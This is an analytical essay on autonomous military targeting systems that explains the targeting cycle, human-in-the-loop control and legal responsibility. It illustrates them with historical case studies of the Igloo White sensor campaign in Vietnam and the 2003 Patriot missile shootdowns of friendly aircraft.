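# Autonomous military targeting systems: whom they serve and who answers for them

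## How targets are chosen, and four questions about whom a system serves

Military targeting is the process of selecting and ranking the objects or people an armed force may act against, and matching a response to each. Machines have been part of it since at least the Vietnam War, when the United States used sensors and computers to find places to bomb. Today software picks out vehicles in satellite and drone images and recommends targets to officers, and some weapons start an attack without further approval. No treaty covers autonomous weapons as a class. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, gave their expert group two more years to work on an instrument whose legal force they have yet to decide, the Turkish outlet A News reported.

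Most public debate about autonomous targeting systems concerns whether a person still decides to attack. Less attention goes to the related question of whether such a system carries out the purposes of the organisation that fields it, or whether the organisation ends up working to maintain the system's speed, output and growth. Both questions depend on how a force chooses its targets, which is a longer and more bureaucratic process than news reports of air strikes suggest.

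### One warehouse, six phases

Suppose an army has to hold a river crossing that enemy guns are shelling. Behind the front, at the edge of a town, the enemy stores artillery shells in a former furniture warehouse next door to a bakery.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which the Pentagon has since revised, divides the handling of such a target into a cycle of six phases. NATO's cycle is much the same. The legal researcher Merel Ekelhof attended targeting courses and exercises and talked to more than fifty practitioners before explaining the cycle to outsiders in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018). The phases often overlap, and the results of the last phase feed back into the first.

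The cycle starts with the commander's objectives. Here the commander might aim to halve the shelling of the crossing within five days without damaging the town's water supply, and choose a measure the staff will later use to judge whether they succeeded.

The next step is target development. Analysts study the enemy artillery as a system of guns, crews, shells and lorries, and look for the part whose loss would matter most. Drone images show lorries at the warehouse every night. A machine can do the detecting and identifying at this stage. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes deep-learning models (programs that learn patterns from many examples) that recognise soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds, and language software that works through intercepted messages. Staff may then vet the target by checking the intelligence behind it. They must validate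 it against the commander's objectives, the law and the force's rules of engagement. A separate no-strike list holds protected places such as hospitals and schools. Targets that pass these checks go onto a ranked list, on which planners draw a line showing how far down their resources will probably reach. If software does the ranking, its score may decide whether the warehouse falls above or below that line.

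In the third phase, planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to bystanders. They might choose a small bomb dropped at eleven at night, because the bakers arrive at three. Planners have long used software for this work. Ekelhof mentions one program that estimates the effects of most non-nuclear weapons and another that estimates collateral damage. The Joint Chiefs add that the decision to strike may not rest on a numerical process alone. In phase four, the commander approves the list and assigns the warehouse to a unit, which plans and flies the mission in phase five.

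The last phase is assessment. A program can compare images from before and after the strike and report a collapsed roof. But the commander asked whether fewer shells now land on the crossing, which is a separate question.

The kill chain, the sequence of steps between detecting a particular target and striking it, is part of the fifth phase. American officers divide it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A sensor finds the warehouse; analysts fix its identity and exact position; someone watches it for changes; the staff check the restrictions, select the weapon and obtain approval; the aircraft attacks; and someone examines the result. For a target already on the list, these steps mostly confirm earlier decisions. If a drone had discovered the shells only that afternoon, the staff would have had to fit the analysis, the legal check and the approval into the same day, or into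 minutes. The Joint Chiefs call this dynamic targeting, as opposed to deliberate targeting. They ask for the same general standard of care in both, but accept that staff may know less about a fleeting target.

Ekelhof mainly criticises the debate on autonomous weapons for concentrating on the fifth phase of targeting, when weapons are used. She estimates that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, nearly all of it before any weapon is launched. If she is right, a program that never fires a weapon can have more influence over who dies than a bomb's guidance system. She also reports a shortage of prepared targets, which makes such programs attractive. Proper analysis of an enemy system can take many months, and governments dislike authorising it against countries with which they are at peace, so NATO could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks of a war's beginning.

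### Machines that recommend and machines that attack

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person to approve, but does not fire. Militaries have used these systems in some form since the 1970s, and the early ones followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without anyone intervening. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the person who activates such a weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. The weapon strikes when its sensors register something that fits a stored "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a certain type of vehicle.

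This definition doesn't require artificial intelligence. It covers landmines and the guns that defend warships against missiles. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons now in use attack objects such as missiles, radars and ships, in places without civilians and under human supervision. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find the usual definition so broad that it could include an assault unit's trained dogs. But a narrow definition can exclude too much. The British Ministry of Defence once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to announce that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose the definition for this reason. The broad definition is more useful for asking who is in charge, because it depends on what the weapon does after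 activation rather than how intelligent it is. In Geneva, the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) provisionally took a similar approach in its *Rolling Text* (2025), which still counts a weapon as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

A person is *in the loop* if each attack needs them to start it, and *on the loop* if the machine starts the attack and they can stop it. In the example, software flags the warehouse, an officer approves it and a pilot releases the bomb, so people are in the loop throughout. The army could instead send a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, to hit any lorry on the warehouse road that fits a profile. An operator who watches the video and can call off the dive is on the loop. If the enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer intervene, so nobody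 is on the loop. Under the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon counts as autonomous even when an operator supervises it and can override it.

The less time an officer has to approve each recommendation, the more a decision-support system resembles an autonomous weapon, though on paper the two are very different. If the software sends one officer 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, the officer has 72 seconds for each. That is enough time to see that the picture shows a building and that the coordinates match it, but not to find out whether last night's lorries carried shells to a warehouse or flour to a bakery. What gets bombed will then depend largely on the threshold at which the software makes a recommendation, much as what the loitering munition attacks depends on its target profile. Ekelhof mentions a milder case from military aviation,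 in which electronic defences release decoys on their own and the crew only flicks a "consent" switch at the start of the mission.

Defence Industry Europe reported in March 2026 that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said people still make the final decision to use force, while AI speeds up work that used to take hours or days. Other American commanders, in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, distinguish between software that supports the kill chain and software that controls it. These statements can both be true, but they are mostly about who has authority, rather than what that person can check. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, in *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, warns that reviewers may "increasingly validate model logic rather than independently challenge it". Psychologists call the underlying habit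 automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should have raised doubt.

Even so, having an officer with 72 seconds differs from having no officer, because the officer can refuse, and a refusal leaves a trace that others can examine. How often reviewers refuse, and what happens to those who do, is probably more informative about a system than what the human role is called.

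### The legal duties and who bears them

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to every means of warfare. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI includes decision-support systems among the uses it covers. Three duties matter most here.

- *Distinction*: a force may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians (unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting) or civilian objects.
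- *Proportionality*: a force may not launch an attack if the civilian harm it expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates.
- *Precautions*: those who plan and carry out an attack must take feasible steps to verify the target and to spare civilians, and must call the attack off if the target turns out to be unlawful.

These duties depend on timing, as the warehouse shows. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a furniture warehouse becomes one through its use, and will normally be a civilian building again once the enemy has removed the shells. The target list won't reflect that change unless somebody checks the building again. This problem is worse with an autonomous weapon, because nobody checks again before the strike. The ICRC concludes that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would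 be lawful, over the whole area and the whole time it is active, and that they can do this only under strict limits on where, for how long and against what it operates.

These duties fall on people, and two kinds of responsibility may follow from a breach. Command responsibility is criminal and personal. Commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. An officer who learns that a unit is deliberately bombing bakeries and does nothing could face trial, even if someone else gave the order. But the doctrine presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime. If the software misclassified flour as shells and everyone acted in good faith, there may have been no crime to prevent. This is one source of what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which somebody ought to answer but nobody meets the conditions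 for blame.

State responsibility, by contrast, does not depend on a court convicting any individual. A state answers for violations by its armed forces, and must end them and make reparation for the damage. But a state cannot be imprisoned, and it can pay compensation without disclosing who did what. Neither doctrine is a particularly good fit for the company that wrote the software. The Geneva drafts contain the principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, which the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed in *Box V* (2026), but that principle does not settle which person has to answer.

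### What "serving the technology" can mean

A weapon has no interests and gains nothing by firing, and a ranking program gains nothing when people act on its list. When people say that an army serves its technology, they can only be referring to the reasons its members act on. An activity serves only the technology if the people carrying it out justify it by the system's output, speed or continued use instead of by the purposes of command.

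Armed forces know this danger. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell staffs to pursue the commander's objectives "rather than simply servicing a list of targets", and not to let the availability of a particular weapon or system drive their decisions. US Air Force doctrine, which Ekelhof quotes, includes a warning that people caught up in the daily routine can slip into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy". The political theorist Langdon Winner called the general pattern "reverse adaptation", in which an organisation changes its ends to suit the means it already has.

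On the fourth day, the warehouse is still twelfth on the list, although the enemy has pulled back its guns and the crossing is quiet. The staff strike it because aircraft are free and the evening briefing opens with the number of targets struck. The attack may well be lawful, since the shells are still there. But nobody at headquarters could say how it helped with the crossing, and the strike will appear in next year's budget request as evidence that the software finds targets.

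High speed and high volume do not establish the charge by themselves. A ship's crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile, so command wants the weapon to act fast. A force that enters a war with too few prepared targets has good reason to want more of them quickly. The test is whether somebody can connect the speed or the volume to an aim that command held independently of the system. This test is hard to apply when aims are vague. Ekelhof notes that the political guidance at the top of NATO's cycle is often very broad, and when almost any strike would fit the guidance, it is tempting to count strikes instead of measuring progress. A system can also serve command faithfully and still be used immorally or illegally. If the commander's purpose is to terrorise the town, a system that carries it out perfectly serves the organisation and helps it commit a crime.

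A system may also serve one part of the organisation against the whole. Suppose the army plans to capture the town next week and use the warehouse, but the air staff wants to destroy it this week to show what its new software can do. Military staffs have procedures to prevent such conflicts. In the Joint Chiefs' example, a force might want to disable mobile phone masts that its own troops rely on, so the masts belong on a list of restricted targets. A system may also serve its supplier. A force that depends on one company for updates, data and engineers may keep using a product because leaving would cost too much, regardless of what the product contributes to the war. Dependence also gives a supplier some power to refuse uses that command wants, and whether it should have that power is a separate dispute. A single strike can involve all of these motives, so the evidence will seldom place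 a system in only one class.

### Four questions to ask of any system

*Who set the purpose?* A useful answer names a person or office and an aim that someone could later find unmet, such as halving the shelling in five days rather than "maintaining pressure". The measure of success matters as much as the stated aim. A force that judges a system by the system's output, such as detections, recommendations or strikes, may already have stopped considering the original purpose.

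*Who or what chose the target?* Choosing a target involves several acts, which different people or machines may perform. Somebody decides what kind of thing counts as a target. Somebody or something then picks a particular building from among thousands, ranks it above others on a list, and starts the attack. The ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch, even with an autonomous weapon. That is correct, but it doesn't settle who or what made the other choices.

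*What could a person know and stop?* To judge an attack, a person needs time and information from some source besides the machine under review, and to stop it they need a working control and the authority to use it. People often have one ability without the other. An operator may have an abort button but no clear picture of the target, while an analyst who can see sacks of flour on the loading dock may have no way to contact the pilot. The Geneva drafts would require human judgement and control, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls on states to keep the detailed measures in that requirement. Governments disagree about how much knowledge and power such control demands.

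*Who answered afterwards?* This is a factual question about whether anyone investigated, published the findings, lost a command, stood trial, paid compensation or changed the software. It is separate from the legal question of who could be liable. Some of these steps may happen without others. If a ministry pays the baker's family but publishes nothing, the state has answered, but no officer, analyst or engineer has had to explain how the warehouse came to be on the list.

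## Igloo White, 1968–1973: a targeting system judged by its own counts

Igloo White was a network of sensors and computers that the US Air Force used to find trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. North Vietnam supplied its war in the South along this web of roads, tracks and rivers through southern Laos. Jungle hid most of the trail from the air, and because Laos was neutral, Washington would not send in large ground forces to block it. By 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had come to think that bombing North Vietnam was failing, and he took up a proposal for a barrier of sensors and air strikes instead. The scientists who designed the barrier warned that the enemy might learn to trick the sensors, as Nalty recounts in *The War against Trucks* (2005), an official Air Force history. The network went into service in late 1967, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo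 White*. From November 1968 until the spring of 1972 the Air Force used it in seven successive bombing campaigns called Commando Hunt.

The purpose of the first campaign plan was "to reduce the flow of enemy resources into South Vietnam", and someone could later check whether the campaign had done so. Planners meant to reduce the flow by destroying trucks and supply dumps and by tying down the people who ran and defended the route.

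### From a tremor to an air strike

Aircraft first dropped the sensors, usually in strings of several along a road. Seismic sensors buried themselves and registered tremors in the ground. Many acoustic sensors hung from the treetops by their parachutes and picked up sounds from as far as a kilometre away. In 1972 the cheapest type cost $619 and a detector for petrol engines cost $2,997. Batteries ran down, so crews had to keep replacing the strings, flying straight and level at low altitude over anti-aircraft guns. *Igloo White*, Correll's magazine history of the programme, puts the number of sensors dropped along the trail at 20,000.

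A circling aircraft relayed the sensors' radio signals to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand, where a unit called Task Force Alpha fed them into two IBM computers. Analysts there looked for strings of sensors set off in sequence. If a convoy set off one string and, ten minutes later, another two kilometres down the road, it was moving at 12 kilometres an hour and should reach a ford six kilometres further on in half an hour. According to Nalty, Task Force Alpha sent such a prediction to an airborne command post, whose staff converted the map reference into a position for the fighters' radio navigation equipment. Two or more F-4 jets then flew to the spot in single file, arrived at the predicted time and covered it with bomblets the size of baseballs. A later version of this technique was called Commando Bolt.

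Igloo White was thus a decision-support system, and people ordered every strike, but they knew little about what they were attacking. The fighter crews aimed at coordinates in the dark. Analysts could listen to some of the sensors, but Colonel Lee Burcham, who ran targeting for Task Force Alpha, recalled that because of radio interference, voices on the tapes might belong to ground crew at a Thai air base or to the Saigon police. Gunship crews had a better view because their aircraft, which were transports fitted with side-firing guns, carried their own night sensors. Task Force Alpha told them where traffic was moving, and they searched for the vehicles themselves. The most heavily armed gunship, the AC-130, received credit for 12,741 of the roughly 21,000 vehicles that the Air Force at first claimed to have destroyed or damaged in the 1970–71 dry season.

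The surveillance equipment cost $1.68 billion, by Nalty's account. Laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft added $450 million, and running the network cost about $200 million a year.

### Counting trucks

Nobody could weigh the supplies that came off the trail, so analysts at Seventh Air Force, the headquarters that ran the campaign, calculated the amount. In the first Commando Hunt, they counted each truck reported destroyed as 2.09 tons of lost supplies and each damaged truck as 0.52 tons. They also assigned values to fires and secondary explosions. They subtracted the total from the cargo they believed had entered Laos and concluded that only 18 per cent had reached the battlefields. They estimated enemy deaths by multiplying the number of bombs dropped by the deaths each bomb was likely to have caused, and arrived at 20,723. Nalty calls the casualty method "an exercise in metaphysics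 rather than mathematics". The headquarters later stopped estimating casualties but kept calculating tonnage.

These figures depended on what aircrews reported. After a Commando Bolt strike, crews could often report only bomb flashes in the dark. General Alton Slay, who ran operations at Seventh Air Force, doubted that anyone could prove the technique had destroyed a single truck.

In the 1969–70 dry season the Air Force tried to check its count by sending reconnaissance jets at first light to photograph places where crews had reported hitting trucks. Over the first six weeks the photographs confirmed 7 of 103 claims. There were reasonable explanations for the low number. The crews' coordinates may have been wrong, bad weather delayed some flights, and the North Vietnamese dragged wrecks off the road before dawn. But the headquarters did not lower its total. When gunship crews later videotaped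 their attacks, interpreters could verify no more than half the reported hits, and a hit did not always destroy the truck. Over four dry seasons the claims came to 46,000 trucks destroyed or damaged. General William Momyer, a former commander of Seventh Air Force, said afterwards that the claims had at times been twice the enemy's entire stock of trucks.

CIA analysts commenting on the claims for November 1967 already allowed for "the inflation known to exist in pilot reporting". By 1972 the Washington agencies corrected for it with a formula that counted three quarters of the trucks reported destroyed and one quarter of those reported damaged. The CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* (1972) applied it to 1971 and got about 15,150 "effective" losses, where the Air Force had reported 17,757 trucks destroyed and another 7,000 or so damaged. The report's other figures support a much larger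 correction. North Vietnam had 10,000 to 12,000 trucks in the early years of the war, imported 36,400 between 1965 and 1971, and ended with 18,000 to 23,000. If those figures are right, it lost between 23,400 and 30,400 trucks from all causes, in North Vietnam as well as Laos, while the formula gives nearly 48,000. The CIA noticed the discrepancy and said that the formula might overstate losses, but also that its import figures might be too low.

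Some officials used the truck count to interpret evidence that could have tested it. Hanoi had ordered 40 per cent more Soviet trucks for 1972 than in any earlier year. *CIA Memorandum on North Vietnamese Trucks* (Negroponte 1972), a White House staff paper, attributed the increase to the heavy losses in Laos. Nalty points out that Hanoi could just as easily have wanted the trucks for the offensive it launched in March 1972.

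The North Vietnamese meanwhile learned what the Americans were looking for. They built dummy truck parks with vehicles of wood and canvas, and put cans of fuel in the carcasses of wrecked trucks. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, defended his unit's figures on the ground that a truck that didn't "blow or burn" did not count as a kill. A wreck with a can of petrol inside met that standard perfectly. Kevin Baker, who in Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026) treats Igloo White as a forerunner of the Pentagon's Maven system, adds that the North Vietnamese herded animals past the sensors and hung buckets of urine in trees to set off chemical detectors. Deception normally makes a weapon look worse. Here a successful decoy wasted an attack and also raised the number of trucks destroyed, so the campaign could look better the more often the enemy fooled it.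 (Ukraine's rewards for confirmed drone hits raise a related problem.)

### Ellul, Winner and reverse adaptation

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul had argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that modern societies no longer control their methods. By "technique" he meant any method rationally developed for efficiency, in offices and schools as much as in factories. Once people compare two methods by their measured results, he reasoned, the more efficient one looks like the only rational choice, and anyone who rejects it loses to a rival who adopts it. The person choosing then does little more than accept the result. Every technique also creates new problems, which people try to solve with more techniques, so the whole system of techniques grows without anyone deciding that it should. Ellul concluded that technique is autonomous, meaning that people judge it by its own criterion, efficiency,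 and moral and political aims can no longer overrule it.

But a method is always efficient at something, and Ellul doesn't fully explain how the original aim drops out. Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) explains more of this. Large technical systems take years and a great deal of money to build, and they work only with a steady supply of funds, materials and demand. The people who run them therefore try to make their surroundings predictable, including what other people want from the system. Winner describes managers who gain influence over their regulators, look for missions to suit their equipment, promote the needs they serve, and discover crises that justify expansion. Through this process of reverse adaptation, people in the organisation come to want what the system can deliver, without any manager having to lie.

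In targeting, the argument is strongest when the aim is hard to observe and the system produces something easy to count. Staff report the count, commanders plan by it, and eventually they describe the aim as a higher count. They then treat bad news about the war as a reason for more sensors and strikes, because the count is the one thing everybody knows how to improve.

In 1968 American analysts were still subtracting truck losses from truck imports to see whether North Vietnam might run out. Then they realised that the Soviet Union and eastern Europe built some 50,000 trucks a month and could replace any number that bombing destroyed. Nalty writes that the war on trucks, much of it fought in Laos, nonetheless became "open-ended", with the aim of destroying as many as possible, and that in 1969 the analysts tended to compare kills with sightings rather than with the enemy's stock. Colonel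 William Skliar, who headed Seventh Air Force's control centre, complained that the Air Force attacked essentially the same choke points every dry season, although trucks kept getting past them.

Commanders had a real need for Task Force Alpha's last big project, although it looks like Winner's search for a mission. After North Vietnam invaded the South in March 1972, General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Saigon, was desperate for some way to find enemy artillery. The unit tried to locate the guns by sound, using more than 700 sensors at a cost of about $5.2 million. The Air Force's own development command had warned that it could not guarantee success, and the unit could not show that the sensors had led to the verified destruction of a single gun.

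### The people who needed the campaign

One can reply to Ellul and Winner that particular people wanted Igloo White to continue and gained from it. The most important was President Nixon, who began withdrawing American troops in 1969 and needed to keep North Vietnam from massing supplies for an offensive before the South Vietnamese could defend themselves. His adviser Henry Kissinger asked government agencies whether the bombing worked. The CIA, the State Department and the Defense Secretary's office were pessimistic, while the Joint Chiefs and field commanders were more encouraging. Kissinger accepted the commanders' view, which suited the withdrawal plan. On this reading, the truck count was useful to the White House whether or not it was accurate.

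Officers had their own motives, and one special operations commander suspected that the airborne controllers who spotted targets were "telling commanders what they want to hear". The evidence that budgets and rivalry between services played a part is weaker. Nalty describes a quarrel over who would control Marine Corps aircraft, and the Joint Chiefs supported the barrier only on condition that the money did not come from other military projects, but neither shows that a service kept the sensors going to protect its share of the budget. Pressure to save money reduced the number of sorties over the trail.

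The campaign may also have partly served its stated purpose. The CIA's *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970), written for Kissinger, rejected the Air Force's way of turning bomb damage into lost supplies because it rested on questionable assumptions and conflicted with other intelligence. It suggested judging the attacks instead by how far they raised the cost of moving supplies and forced Hanoi to divert people to maintain and defend the trail. By that standard the bombing had an effect, since tens of thousands of people worked on the trail under attack. Thomas Thayer, who had run a Pentagon office that analysed the war, thought the air strikes probably put a ceiling on the fighting in the South, but a "pretty high" one.

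Estimates of how much cargo got through vary so widely that we can conclude very little from them. Seventh Air Force first reported that less than 12 per cent of the cargo entering Laos in the 1970–71 dry season had completed the journey, with the rest destroyed or used up on the way. Momyer later put it at about a quarter. Thayer, considering the war as a whole, thought more than two thirds of what started down the trail reached the battlefield. The sceptics in Washington believed ten to fifteen truckloads a day were enough to sustain the war in the South, in which case even very heavy losses would not have stopped it. Momyer took the absence of a major offensive between 1969 and 1971 as proof of success, but Hanoi may have been waiting for the Americans to leave.

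The invasion force had tanks, artillery and large quantities of supplies that the sensors had missed. General Lucius Clay, then the Air Force commander in the Pacific, asked how this could have happened. His analyst C. V. Sturdevant replied that the estimates had been wrong because the network covered only the roads the Americans knew about.

### What would tell the two readings apart

Ambitious officers and sincere believers could both have produced the inflated truck counts, so the counts don't show whether Igloo White served the White House and the commanders or they had come to serve it. A better test is what they did once they had a better use for the aircraft. If the system served them, they should have been able to drop it then, however good its figures were, whereas if they had come to serve it, they should have kept supplying it with aircraft.

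Commanders ended Commando Hunt in the spring of 1972. The 1970–71 season had produced the highest truck claims of the war, but once the invasion began, they moved their aircraft to the battlefields and to North Vietnam's ports and railways. The evidence therefore favours the view that people at the top were using the system for their own purposes.

Inside Seventh Air Force, Winner's account fits better. The staff ordered photographs of the wrecks, found 7 trucks out of 103, and kept its total. It probably would not have ordered the photographs if it had been protecting figures it knew to be false. This suggests that its officers believed the count and no longer had another way to judge whether the campaign worked, although the CIA had suggested judging the bombing by what enemy forces in the South could do. The most direct evidence would be a staff paper explaining why the headquarters preferred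 to keep counting trucks. If the reasons were budgets and promotions, the counting served people's interests even there. If the staff could no longer see how enemy activity in the South related to their work, that would be reverse adaptation.

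## Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003: people supervising an automatic weapon

During the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two aircraft from their own side and killed three airmen. In Igloo White, people had ordered every strike, though they could see little of what they were bombing. A Patriot battery could also fire without an order, in which case the soldiers at its screens had to notice any mistake in time to stop the launch.

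A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station. Its computer follows each object the radar detects, called a track, and classifies it by its flight path and other characteristics. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only when an operator authorises it, so a person is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless an operator halts it, so the person is on the loop.

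The engineering psychologist John Hawley worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, later at the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, where friendly aircraft also flew and mistakes were more likely. The Army fielded it in 1984 with guidance not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because people could not carry out the steps of such an engagement fast enough. Despite stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home confident in the automatic mode and reduced both the training of Patriot crews and the experience it required of them. Hawley argued against this in 1992, by his own account without success.

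### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names its crew as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator. They had just begun their descent when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at about 18,000 feet and killed them both.

A British board of inquiry reconstructed what the battery's crew had seen, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises its findings. The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was flying straight at them. They sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, and got no reply. They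 had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its descent matched criteria that covered such missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. If the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little training time on false alarms.

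The crew had few other ways to identify the track. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could not try the second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew talked to headquarters through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. According to FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained, had up to 50 tracks to monitor, and had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. That success is unlikely to have made them more suspicious of the symbol.

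The board says the crew launched the missile, whereas Hawley attributes both shootings to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. This difference may not have much affected the outcome for the Tornado, because the soldiers were relying on the same classification whether they pressed a button or declined to intervene.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so they could not fire until somebody switched them to ready.

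On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery mistook his plane for an Iraqi missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the events, citing a summary by US Central Command, the headquarters for the region. The battery alerted a command centre, which also identified the plane as a missile. Seconds later the crew of a second battery, closer to the front, detected the plane and concluded that a missile was heading towards them. Each report made personnel at the other sites more confident in the identification.

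Accounts of the next step differ. According to the Post, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the tactical director, the officer in charge there, only ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready as a precaution. Because the battery was still in automatic mode, that order was enough to make it fire. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a Texas television report that relies on unnamed Army sources, supports Hawley's version. If that version is right, the precaution failed because the tactical director either didn't know what mode the battery was in or forgot under pressure.

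Hawley adds that electromagnetic interference had produced the track on the radar and that there was no real missile. The interceptor flew towards the false track, searched for a target with its own seeker and found White's aircraft.

Riggs describes a tab on the console that would have shown whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anybody could look at the data. About 100 miles to the south, another battery saw the second F/A-18 in White's flight displayed as a ballistic missile. That battery also had orders to launch, but its officers had more time, examined the flight data and held their fire. The next day, the battery that had shot White down had fifteen missiles on its display at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the display and did nothing.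 These two episodes suggest that people can supervise such a weapon if they have time to check it or good reason to doubt it, but the episodes are hard to verify because none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

### What the inquiries blamed

The British board listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot and how the Army used it: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's faulty IFF equipment, the planning of air routes, and misleading instructions for aircraft flying without IFF. The board also established that the navigator had not switched the IFF equipment off. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure in the Tornado, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*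 (2004). It found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and had not been negligent, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the campaign. It criticised the encrypted IFF system, which had already worked badly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also found that air-defence systems shared far less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, it criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, as unsuited to the war in Iraq.

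The inquiry into White's death came closer to blaming an individual. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but that the published summary gave no details. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement once the missile was in the air. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In December 2004, twenty months after the shooting, a Central Command spokeswoman announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

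White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible, but he blamed the Army for not telling pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles. A battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but according to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, the warning had not reached units in Kuwait. That failure occurred higher in the chain of command, and reprimanding the tactical director would not have fixed it. Command responsibility doesn't help much here either, since these crews apparently fired in good faith.

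Hawley says the Army added oversight of engagement decisions and began teaching trainees to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017 it had not lengthened training substantially, and crews in operational tests still made similar mistakes when events did not follow the script.

### Why watching a machine is hard

After the shootings, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody can reliably do so. People are bad at watching for rare events over long periods, and they have less and less reason to look closely at a system that usually works. When something goes wrong, they need time to understand it before they can act. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes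 on-the-loop control as perhaps no more than a veto with a time limit. She adds that automation bias gets stronger under the high pressure and stress typical of war.

Operators' skills also fade from lack of practice when the computer does the routine work, yet operators have to take over in the unusual cases, which are the most difficult. A simulator helps only if it can reproduce those cases. Riggs says that in Kuwait the trainer from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, could not get the system to replicate the false tracks for practice. The Army made this worse by rewarding correctly executed drills in training and by moving people to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley argues that more automation often calls for more expertise, because an operator has to understand how the computer reaches a classification in order to know when to doubt it.

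This differs from Winner's reverse adaptation because the Army's aim was still to stop missiles. But the Army adapted its crews to an idea of what the machine could do by itself, which left them less able to correct it.

Even an alert and skilled operator needs information besides the classification on the screen. In White's case the two batteries and the command centre appeared to confirm each other, but agreement between radars is strong evidence only if their errors have separate causes. Suppose each of three radars has a 1 in 100 chance of showing a false missile. If the errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong one time in a million. If a single source of interference can cause the false reading on all three, that chance could be close to 1 in 100. An operator can't tell from three matching reports which situation applies. The speed data also came from radar, but it would have let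 the crew check the missile symbol against a measurement.

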